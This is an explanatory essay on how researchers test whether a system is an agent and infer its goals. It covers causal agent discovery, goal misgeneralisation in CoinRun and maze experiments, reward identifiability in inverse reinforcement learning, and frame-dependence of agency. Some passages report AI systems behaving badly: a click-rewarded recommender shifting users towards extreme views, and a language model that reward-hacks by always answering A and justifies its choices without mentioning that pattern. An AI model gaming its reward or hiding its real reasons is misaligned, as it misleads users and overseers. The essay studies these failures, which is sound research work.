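A mouse starts in the middle square of a row of three and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

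The model has three object-level variables, which take new values on every run: the mouse's choice, its position and its utility. The choice affects the position, which affects the utility. Each object-level variable has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism variable is the mouse's decision rule for the choice, p for the position and q for the utility.

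An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. Picking the mouse up on one run and putting it in the left-hand square is an object-level intervention. The mouse had no warning, so it can't have adapted its choice. Treating the floor so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, on this run and every later one, is a mechanism intervention. The mouse can learn about this change from repeated runs, and the experimenter waits until its behaviour settles before recording the new decision rule. The best choice depends on both mechanisms:

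| p (moves as chosen) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

To find out whether one variable directly affects another, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second changes. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.1 makes the mouse switch from right to left, so the experimenter draws an arrow from q to the decision rule. Lowering p to 0.25 has the same effect, so the experimenter draws an arrow from p to the decision rule too.

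These arrows are unusual because causal modellers normally assume that mechanisms don't respond to each other. For example, the same law relates altitude to air temperature in every country, however high the country is. The mouse's decision rule breaks this assumption because it responds to the mechanisms that determine the mouse's position and utility, both of which come after the choice.

The arrows don't yet distinguish what the mouse wants from what it merely uses, since it responds to both the ice and the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add two tests, each of which cuts a link:

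- The experimenter removes a variable's effect on whatever comes after it. If the mouse gets cheese at random wherever it ends up, it has no reason to care how slippery the floor is, so its position was only a means. Nothing in the model comes after the utility, so there is no link to cut and the mouse goes on responding to q.
- The experimenter removes the effects of the choice itself, for instance by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it chose. If it now stops responding to q, it had been responding because of what its choice would bring about.

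An arrow that passes both tests is called "terminal". It runs from one variable's mechanism to another's, and the algorithm labels the first variable a utility and the second a decision. Here the only terminal arrow runs from q to the decision rule, so the mouse's choice is a decision, getting the cheese is its utility, and the mouse's position is neither. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, either directly or through other decisions and utilities.

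Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions. The most demanding is that agents respond optimally to every intervention. Agents must also never switch between equally good rules without a reason, and the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on the earlier ones in any way.

Another assumption concerns how agents relate to each other, and Kenton and colleagues give two cases that violate it. If a robot assists a person and shares their utility, the algorithm merges the two into one agent. If an agent can affect its own utility only by influencing a second agent's decision, the algorithm misses the first agent.

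The procedure can still expose mistakes that are hard to see in an ordinary diagram. A recommendation system that is rewarded for clicks may push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it would have no incentive to change the user. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, point out that this depends on where the model comes from. If developers fit it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions and therefore the system's policy, so the system would be adapting to its own influence on people.

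### What counts as adapting

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn the heater on whenever the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

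Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a training program adjusts a policy towards actions that earn reward. Once the policy is frozen after training, it won't adapt to a change in what its actions do. The policy is therefore generally not an agent, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They regard it as an insight that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents comes from whatever created them.

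This seems right, but it means almost any artefact and its maker together count as an agent. If a plumber picked the rock to fit the pipe, for example, the rock and the plumber together are an agent. We learn little from this about whether the artefact itself is goal-directed.

A reader of the forum post *Discovering Agents* objected to the wording about frozen policies. The reader argued that a learnt policy is a description of behaviour, or a stored copy of one, and that only the physical object acting on the policy could be an agent. This is a fair correction, but a robot running a frozen policy still doesn't count as an agent, because it won't adapt either.

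Language models are harder to classify. Their weights, the numbers set in training, normally stay fixed during use, but their output depends on the context window, the text they can take into account at once. Some networks can get better at a new task by reading a record of their own attempts and rewards, without any change to their weights. If such a network took the mouse's place and the ice changed halfway through a long series of runs, it might start choosing left.

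Whether this counts as adapting depends on what the experimenter calls the policy. If the policy is the whole mapping from records to moves, it never changed, because it always included the instruction to go left after a record like this one. But the policy could also be the rule that the network follows once it has read the record, and that rule did change. The second definition seems better, because under the first a mouse whose brain learns in a fixed way would also fail to be an agent, and so might a person. However, the second definition means that a model with frozen weights can be an agent if it learns enough within its context.

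### The dispute over mechanism variables

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, raise a more general form of this problem, objecting that the definition does not specify what makes a variable a mechanism. For example, a mouse perceives where the cheese is and moves towards it. An observer can model this using ordinary variables alone, or can draw essentially the same model with mechanism variables. The algorithm finds an agent only in the second version. MacDermott and colleagues' own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, gives both versions the same score.

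Kenton and colleagues make the distinction between mechanism and object-level interventions partly testable, because only a mechanism intervention lasts long enough for the system to learn about it. This works well when the system learns and acts at separate times, as with a policy that developers train and then freeze, but badly when it learns while it acts, because the same information can be an observation within one run or something the system learns for later runs.

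MacDermott and colleagues also object that the algorithm assumes some variables in the model represent utilities. They prefer to treat a utility as a hypothesis that the observer adds to the model. This difference matters less than it may seem, because Kenton and colleagues' algorithm does work out which variables are utilities, and both methods are limited to the variables the experimenter has included.

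Two further objections are that the algorithm gives a yes-or-no answer, though agency seems to come in degrees, and that it is theoretical, whereas MacDermott and colleagues could run theirs. The core of the experiment survives all four objections. An experimenter can still change what a system's actions bring about, give it a stated opportunity to learn, and compare its behaviour before and after, without first deciding which variables are mechanisms. The result then describes how the system adapts, for example whether it can do so alone, as a mouse can, or only through retraining, as a frozen policy does.

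### Moving the coin

Researchers have also run simpler versions of this experiment on trained systems, some before Kenton and colleagues published their definition. They usually move the thing that earns the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. They trained neural networks for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the character still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

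This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in a new situation stays competent but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. A system that had lost its competence would have died or got stuck. The trained networks didn't ignore the coin completely, though. They missed it less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated a character would if the coin were invisible and it could hit the coin only by accident.

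"Reach the end" could still mean reaching the wall or moving right. To separate these, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall. It kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

The training method used two linked networks, a critic that estimates future reward and an actor that learns to choose moves the critic rates highly. The critic gave its highest ratings to positions next to the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no clear difference to its ratings. So the actor ran past the place the critic rated highest. Kenton and colleagues model such a pair as two agents, with the critic's rating as the actor's utility. That model may describe how the actor adapts during training, but here it would have poorly predicted how the actor behaved once frozen.

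Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the reward did not determine this preference. In another game, which rewarded opening chests with keys, they trained a network on levels with more chests than keys and tested it on levels with more keys than chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it already had.

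Langosco and colleagues used the formula from *Agents and Devices* to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. They tested it on paths they had generated themselves in a 20 by 20 grid. The formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old location came from an agent, but only 0.07 for mostly random paths.

On this approach the frozen CoinRun policy can be an agent, but by Kenton and colleagues' definition it is not. Both verdicts make sense, because "go right" predicts the character's moves well in levels the policy was not trained on, but the policy keeps moving right even when that no longer earns reward. A thermostat would be expected to do the same, switching as before after its heater was rewired.

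### How large a change training notices

Retraining is closer to Kenton and colleagues' own test, with the training process as the candidate agent. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the trained agent to find it anywhere. In a maze, however, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on location until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large area.

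In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how common "distinguishing" levels have to be. These are levels where a policy can pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still do badly on the right one. In one of their mazes, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and only levels with the cheese elsewhere can distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner".

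They proved that ordinary training can miss the difference between the two goals when few levels distinguish them. Suppose the highest possible score in any level is 1, and 1% of levels distinguish the goals. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that only gets within 0.01 of the best possible average score may settle on such a mouse. In the experiments, the share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Ordinary training kept producing mice that went to the corner until the share reached about 10%. In another maze, where the wrong goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough for ordinary training to avoid the wrong goal.

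When 1 level in 1,000 had the cheese away from the corner, the best policy was to follow the cheese, but ordinary training still produced a policy that went to the corner. This result undermines the assumption that an agent responds optimally to every intervention. An experimenter who made only this small change to the levels would have wrongly concluded that the training process doesn't adapt. So a failure to adapt is weak evidence unless the change was large enough for the system to detect.

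To fix this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose continually choosing the training levels where the policy has the most regret, meaning its score falls furthest short of the best achievable. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, these tend to be the levels with the cheese away from the corner, so the mouse gets more practice on them. If training comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the policy will score within ε of the best achievable on any new mixture of the same levels.

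Existing methods only approximate this ideal. In the corner maze, every regret-based method avoided the wrong goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing ones, a share at which ordinary training had failed. The most flexible method worked in all three environments, at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, when the researchers gave it the exact best score for each level. When it had to estimate that score, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests.

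A similar confusion of goals can arise in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Rewarding correct answers therefore also rewarded choosing A, and the trained model pursued that position. The paper compares this with a 2023 experiment in which A was the answer to every worked example in the prompt. Models gave reasons for choosing A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. A model can thus learn the same pattern from training or from its prompt.

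The 2026 paper treats its result as goal misgeneralisation, but the result is a weaker case than CoinRun. The policy "always answer A" is as short as any description of a goal, and following it takes no skill, whereas the CoinRun character still had to get past its enemies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when a system learns a simpler goal, and shortcut learning when it learns only a simpler policy. A preference for the letter A fits the description of a simpler policy at least as well as that of a simpler goal.

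Even in the mazes, the mice didn't always switch cleanly from one goal to the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and put the cheese in 122 positions. As distinguishing levels became more common or the training method improved, the mouse reached the cheese in more of these positions. A mouse that reaches the cheese in some positions but not others could have a goal between reaching the corner and getting the cheese, or it could want the cheese and be bad at finding it.

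## Why behaviour does not fix one split between goal and competence

Watching a mouse for longer may not show whether it wants something other than cheese or is just bad at finding cheese. The agent ontology explains the mouse's policy, which an observer can record, by a reward function and a planner, which the observer has to infer. The reward function scores each step by how much the mouse wants it. The planner is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the mouse's skill, bias and error. Many pairs of planner and reward function give the same policy, much as many pairs of numbers multiply to twelve.

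### Ambiguity when the observer assumes a planner

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, usually by assuming in advance how the agent plans. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the behaviour was optimal and still found a large set of rewards that fitted it. At the extreme, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, because no outcome is worth more than another. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it also leaves the best policy unchanged, but this ambiguity is harmless because it keeps preferences in the same order. To choose among the rewards, Ng and Russell proposed a heuristic that picks the one that separates the observed policy most clearly from worse ones.

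Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the zero-reward example gives people the wrong impression that behaviour can never identify a reward. If the planner is noisy, a mouse with a constant reward, such as zero, would choose at random, so a constant reward can't explain a mouse that usually goes to the cheese.

A mouse has two states, hungry and full, and two actions, eat and sleep. Eating always leaves it full and sleeping leaves it hungry. In either state, it eats four times in five. Suppose it maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability (a common model of a noisy planner), discounts each step's reward to 0.9 of the previous step's, and gets a reward that depends only on its state. If the reward for being full is d higher than the reward for being hungry, the odds of eating are e^(0.9d) to 1. The observed odds are 4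 to 1, so d = ln 4 / 0.9 = 1.54. The behaviour therefore fixes the reward up to an added constant. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general condition for this, which concerns how actions change the state. The mouse meets the condition because its two actions lead to different states.

If the reward may also depend on the action, the same lecture note proves that no amount of data can determine it. Suppose the mouse gets an extra 4.5 for eating when hungry, −0.5 for eating when full, −5 for sleeping when full, and nothing for sleeping when hungry. A hungry mouse that eats and then sleeps gets 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. If it eats for ever, it gets 4.5 and then loses 0.5 at every step, and these discounted losses also add up to 4.5. The total is the same whatever the mouse does, so adding these numbers to any reward, which is called potential shaping, changes none of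 its choices.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a policy under this kind of planner. Leaving out the time index, it is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)]

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, γ is the discount factor (0.9 for the mouse), and s′ is the next state. The function ν gives the value of being in each state, and the observer can choose it freely, provided that the policy gives every action some chance. So an observer can decide first how well off the mouse is when full and when hungry, and then find a reward that makes its behaviour optimal. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, and notes a further freedom: the reward can be anything in situations that the system never reaches.

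Recent methods therefore choose among the rewards by convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a constraint that picks one reward from each set of equivalent ones. For games with several players, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) replaces the search for the exact reward with a search for one that roughly preserves the players' best responses. These choices are sensible for predicting behaviour, but they don't show which of the equivalent rewards the mouse really has.

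### Leaving the planner open

The figure of 1.54 depends on assuming that the mouse seeks high rewards. If its planner seeks low ones, the same meals imply that being *hungry* is worth 1.54 more.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer from behaviour without any such assumption. Their observer already knows the full policy, meaning what the agent would do in every state, so it has nothing left to learn by watching.

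They prove that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p turns R into π. The proof is to let p be the planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. Behaviour therefore rules out no rewards, and it rules out only planners that could not produce the observed policy under any reward.

A planner that ignores its reward may look like a trick, but there are other problems. Suppose the mouse now eats whenever it is hungry and sleeps whenever it is full. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward that would produce this policy.

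| Planner | Eat when hungry | Sleep when hungry | Eat when full | Sleep when full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

According to the first pair, the mouse wants nothing. According to the second, it wants to do exactly what it does and never makes a mistake. According to the third, it hates everything it does and gets every decision wrong. In such a small world, the second pair is close to how a zoologist would describe the mouse. In a real maze, though, that pair's reward would just list every move the mouse makes in every situation, with a 1 beside each.

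This matters to anyone who wants to help the mouse get what it wants. A helper's regret is the gap between the reward it achieves and the most it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Everitt and colleagues (2017) for the result that, whatever the helper does, some reward function gives it at least half of the greatest possible regret. A helper's score under −R is the negative of its score under R, so its regrets under R and −R add up to the whole gap between the best and worst possible scores under R. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half the gap or more. For example, feeding the mouse might be worth either +1 or −1, with not feeding it worth the opposite. A helper who tosses a coin then has an average regret of 1 out of a possible 2, and no strategy can guarantee less. The bound describes the worst case but doesn't give its probability.

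### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that preferring simple hypotheses doesn't solve this problem, even though it usually solves problems of this kind and "the mouse hates everything it does" sounds contrived. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

In the simplest pair that fits the policy, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so a program for the policy needs to be only slightly longer than a program for the pair. A few more instructions then turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy one, they are "score 1 for what the policy does and 0 for anything else, then take the highest". The program for each degenerate pair therefore needs to be at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair. Negating both the planner and the reward of any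 pair also leaves the policy unchanged and adds very little length, so a sensible reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

Both steps are proved only for a "reasonable" programming language, here meaning one that can express the few operations involved in at most c extra bits. There is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language. The complexities that any two languages assign differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language that encodes the sensible pair as a single 0 and gives every other pair an enormously long code.

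In most uses of a simplicity prior, the constant hardly matters because evidence eventually outweighs it. Here, all the remaining pairs of goal and competence predict the same behaviour, so further observation never changes the odds between them. If each extra bit halves a pair's weight, a ten-bit advantage fixes the odds at about 1,000 to 1, and that advantage may depend only on the observer's choice of description language.

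Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and that a preference for simplicity would therefore rule it out. They argue for this informally. A sensible account of a person would have to include the size of each bias in each situation, for example why irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers seem to affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. And despite a very long search, nobody has found a simple procedure for getting from behaviour to a sensible pair. These are decent reasons, but simplicity can't identify the sensible pair even if the conjecture is false, because the sensible pair would then only tie with the degenerate ones.

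Changing the measure of complexity doesn't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that penalising computing time leaves the indifferent pair among the simplest, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Penalising only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has one part that adds almost no complexity. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the others could still meet that requirement.

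### Utility over whole histories

A related problem affects coherence arguments, which are arguments for utility maximisation such as the money pump. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues, crediting Rohin Shah, that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. One such function gives 1 point whenever the agent does what its policy would do after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. This is the greedy pair again, with whole histories in place of states. So saying that a system maximises *some* utility function doesn't rule out any behaviour.

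One reply is that utility should depend only on the state of the world, with no record of the actions that led to it. This makes the claim that an agent maximises utility testable again. Suppose the mouse that eats when hungry and sleeps when full plans perfectly. It would always eat if being full were better, and always sleep if being hungry were better. It does neither, so the only utility function that fits its behaviour values both states equally. If complete indifference is excluded, the mouse isn't maximising anything.

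But the restriction also rules out the natural explanation, that the mouse wants food when hungry and rest when full. The observer could let utility also depend on tiredness, or on how long ago the mouse last ate. Each addition allows more behaviour to count as maximising, until the "state" contains the whole history and any behaviour counts. To decide where to stop, the observer has to assume something about what agents care about that can't be inferred from the behaviour.

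Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments still give a reason to expect advanced AI to be goal-directed, meaning that it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The two positions are partly compatible, because the force Grace describes would affect how systems change over time, while the construction shows only that an observer can't conclude from a record of behaviour alone that a system is maximising something in any interesting sense.

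### What else an observer could use

The usual way to choose one split is to assume that the agent is roughly rational. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how wrong such an assumption can be before it misleads the observer. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, inverse reinforcement learning tolerates no error. It tolerates more if the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, in which every action has some chance but better actions are more probable. This observer will still find the best policy as long as the agent gives every action some chance and takes the best actions most often. To rank *all* policies correctly, though, the observer can be wrong only about how noisy the agent is.

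Even small errors about the discount factor or the effects of actions are much more dangerous. Suppose that when the mouse on the ice chooses right, it reaches the right-hand square with probability 0.75. Adding 1,000 to the reward for arriving there and subtracting 3,000 for slipping the other way changes nothing on average, because 0.75 × 1,000 − 0.25 × 3,000 = 0, so the mouse behaves as before. But if the ice changes slightly and the probability rises to 0.76, the same adjustments add 40 to the value of choosing right. With the signs reversed, they would subtract 40. A reward that fits the mouse's behaviour perfectly on one floor can therefore favour the wrong choice on an almost identical one. An observer could reasonably rule out such extreme rewards, but this would be another assumption about what mice want.

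The discount factor is also a practical concern. Most methods assume that people discount the future exponentially, but Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that a hyperbolic curve describes people better. They also prove that tiny errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This result is less worrying because their proof covers only agents whose rewards are close to zero.

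Watching the mouse on several floors helps with this sort of ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a learned reward will transfer to new environments if the training environments differ enough, even when the observer can't identify the reward completely. Skalse and Abate's negative result doesn't conflict with this proof, because it concerns learning in a single environment.

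Observing an agent in more environments doesn't reveal its goal if its planner is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent does in every state, and the state can include the floor. The same limit applies to the experiments in which researchers moved the coin or the cheese. If we assume that the mouse is fairly good at getting what it wants, these experiments can distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants to reach the corner. Without that assumption, a mouse that always reaches the cheese might be trying to avoid it and failing.

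The pairs do predict different behaviour if the goal changes and the planner stays the same. An indifferent mouse would carry on as before, but a greedy one would behave differently. Turning a thermostat's dial is such a test, and it shows that the thermostat's behaviour depends on the dial. We can run the test only because we know how engineers build thermostats and which part sets the target. Even then, the readings alone don't exclude a thermostat that aims to avoid the temperature on its dial and always fails. We exclude it because we know what the engineers wanted.

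Knowing a system's origins is less useful when its makers don't choose its goal directly. The CoinRun researchers knew exactly which reward they had used in training, but the character ran past the coin. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the hope that origins could help in the human case, because many human biases might turn out to be the best use of limited computation in some ancestral environment. They think this would be extremely hard to work out, and it assumes people want roughly what evolution "wants", which they say is certainly false.

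Their example of the problem is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and only four tens would beat it. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites, but each leads her to call because she estimates her chances of winning differently in each case. Seeing which calculation she ran might show which goal she has, but only if we already knew what the parts of the calculation stood for.

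Most people would try to settle it by watching Alice play a hand in which she could see Bob's cards. This works well in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it relies on assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a reasonable way to get it. They call these normative assumptions and think that people must largely share them, since people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. This agreement has limits, and they cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. She traced the difference to their cultures' ideas of what a person is, not to how much either group knew.

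## Whether agency depends on how the observer describes the system

Every method described so far requires the observer to supply something first, such as a list of goals, a set of variables or an assumption about how the agent plans. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this can't be avoided. They hold that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of choices the observer must make before measuring.

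Abel and colleagues start from a definition of agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) lists its three conditions as individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. Abel and colleagues split normativity into two conditions. In their version, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They claim that each condition depends on an arbitrary choice.

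### The four choices

To check for a boundary, the observer must first decide where to draw it. Abel and colleagues borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. If the person is feeling the floor with the stick, the stick works much like a hand, and we would naturally count it as part of the person. If the person is looking at the stick, it belongs to the surroundings.

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the choice of where to draw the line between agent and environment also affects the mathematics of learning programs. A program that learns to play a video game often shrinks the screen image before passing it to a neural network. The shrinking step and the network's first few layers can each be counted as part of the agent or part of its environment without changing how the program behaves.

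Jiang's simplest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and one possible action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell A from B and estimates that the action is worth 0.5. If we treat this limitation as part of the agent, the action's true values are 1 and 0, and the estimate is wrong in both situations. If we treat it as part of the environment, there is only one situation, with a random reward, and 0.5 is right. A standard type of theorem guarantees the learner an average reward of at least −0.5 under the first description and 0.5 under the second, although it actually gets 0.5 under both.

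Even the best policy can change when we redescribe the game. In another of Jiang's examples, a player's moves determine its chance of winning a lottery at the end of a game. We can redescribe the lottery as a final choice between two buttons, where the winning button depends on something the player can't see. An agent that *could* see it would win by pressing the right button every time, so its earlier moves wouldn't matter. A player who copied those moves would learn nothing about how to improve its chances.

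The second condition requires a choice of causal variables. When a wrecking ball hits a wall, the wall's movement comes from the ball, whereas a bird's flapping seems to start in the bird. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their test for agents depends on which variables the model includes. The thermostat is a case where two sets of variables give opposite answers, which Abel and colleagues don't work through. Kenton and colleagues' test finds no agent in a model of the thermostat and its room alone, but finds one if the model also covers the design process.

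The observer needs a principle that separates meaningful goals from empty ones. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, whatever its input. If any goal that fits the behaviour counts, the thermostat has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and even a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. If a goal must also improve the observer's predictions, the thermostat has none, because the observer can predict its behaviour just as well by knowing that it always sends the same signal.

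The last choice is which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. A working thermostat adapts if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts, because it always responds to the same temperature in the same way. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier theorem, by some of the same researchers, that any policy can count as adaptive or not depending on this choice.

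### How much the argument establishes

A system has to meet all four conditions, so changing one choice can change whether it counts as an agent. But observers who choose differently don't always disagree. A person with a stick weighs more than the same person without it, but that doesn't make weight depend on the observer, because the two boundaries pick out different things to weigh. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary may seem different from the other conditions for this reason, so they don't rest their case on it alone.

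Some of the other disagreements disappear when observers say exactly what they mean. Two observers can disagree about whether a thermostat "adapts" and both be right, if one means that it responds to the temperature and the other means that it can't adjust to a rewired heater. An observer who includes the wrecking ball has a better model of the wall than one who leaves it out. The choice of a principle for attributing goals is harder to dismiss, because different accounts of a system's goals can fit everything it does.

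Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical. They don't define reference frames formally or prove theorems about them, though they think the field already has what it needs to do both. Nobody seems to have formalised their four-part frame since. Barandiaran's conditions may be part of the difficulty. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, McGregor objected in 2016 that these conditions were hard to formalise mathematically, and proposed using the intentional stance to interpret systems from outside.

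*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) explicitly includes the observer's choices in its definition of agency. Under this definition, whether something is an agent depends on what counts as outside it, which large-scale objects the observer tracks, how far ahead the observer looks, and what policy maintains the system. The paper argues that this doesn't make agency an arbitrary effect of observation, because it compares systems only under matching choices. That precaution is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how the results of observers who make different choices are related.

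### Whether observers produce agents

Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that "observers produce agents". A goal-directed system reaches the same end from many starting points, as when a footballer scores from almost anywhere on the pitch. Its entropy falls, because it can start in many states but end in only a few. Samengo also argues the converse, that whenever a system's entropy falls, an observer can treat its final states as a goal.

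Her main example is a gas in two connected chambers. A demon, an imaginary creature from a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, works a door between them, letting molecules pass from right to left but never back. Suppose there are ten molecules and we record only which chamber each one is in. They could start in any of 2^10 = 1,024 arrangements, but they all end up on the left. An observer who looks only at the gas could say that it wants to shrink, and would predict its behavior well.

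But the laws of physics are reversible, so the information about where the molecules started can't vanish. It is now in the demon's memory. If the observer includes the demon and its memory in the system, the entropy stays constant and the goal disappears. Samengo thinks the same is true of living things. A plant seems to grow purposefully because we define it as the part that grows each spring and leave out the dirt on the ground each autumn.

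This shows that some boundaries reveal a fall in entropy and others hide it, but it doesn't show that the observer produces the fall. Once someone has drawn a line around the gas, whether its entropy falls depends on the demon. If the demon sometimes stopped working, the claim that the gas wants to shrink would fail at those times. Samengo partly agrees, writing that "merits are shared" between the observer and the world, and that the tree of life develops whether or not anyone divides it into agents. She also warns that people who see intentions behind everything predict badly.

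A second difficulty is that the criterion is too easy to meet. Hot tea loses entropy as it cools to room temperature from any starting point, so on this view an observer could say it wants to be at room temperature. Samengo answers that observers ascribe purposes only when the source of the order is hidden or would take too many resources to represent. This is close to Dennett's view that goals are useful for prediction, with the physics explaining why such patterns exist.

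Observers also seem to be agents, so something would have to produce them too. Samengo suggests that brains create selves the same way they ascribe agency to other things, so the observer and the observed are in the same brain. She admits she can't complete this part of her account.

### Whether relative means subjective

Velocity is relative to a frame without being subjective. If a train moves at 30 metres per second and a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second relative to the train, the passenger moves at 31 metres per second relative to the ground. Anyone who knows the train's speed can calculate one of the passenger's speeds from the other, and in both frames the passenger approaches the front of the carriage at 1 metre per second. *Quantum reference frames for general symmetry groups* gives similar rules for converting reversibly between frames attached to quantum systems.

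The comparison shows that agency could be both relative and objective, but not that it is, because no general rule connects the frames that Abel and colleagues describe. An observer who knows that a system is an agent in one frame, and knows how a second frame differs, usually has to examine the system again to tell whether it is an agent in the second.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a rule for one kind of change in description, from a detailed causal model to a coarser one. An observer can predict the effect of an intervention in coarse terms either by working it out in the detailed model and translating the result, or by translating the intervention and working out its effect in the coarse model. If both methods always give the same answer, the coarse model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one.

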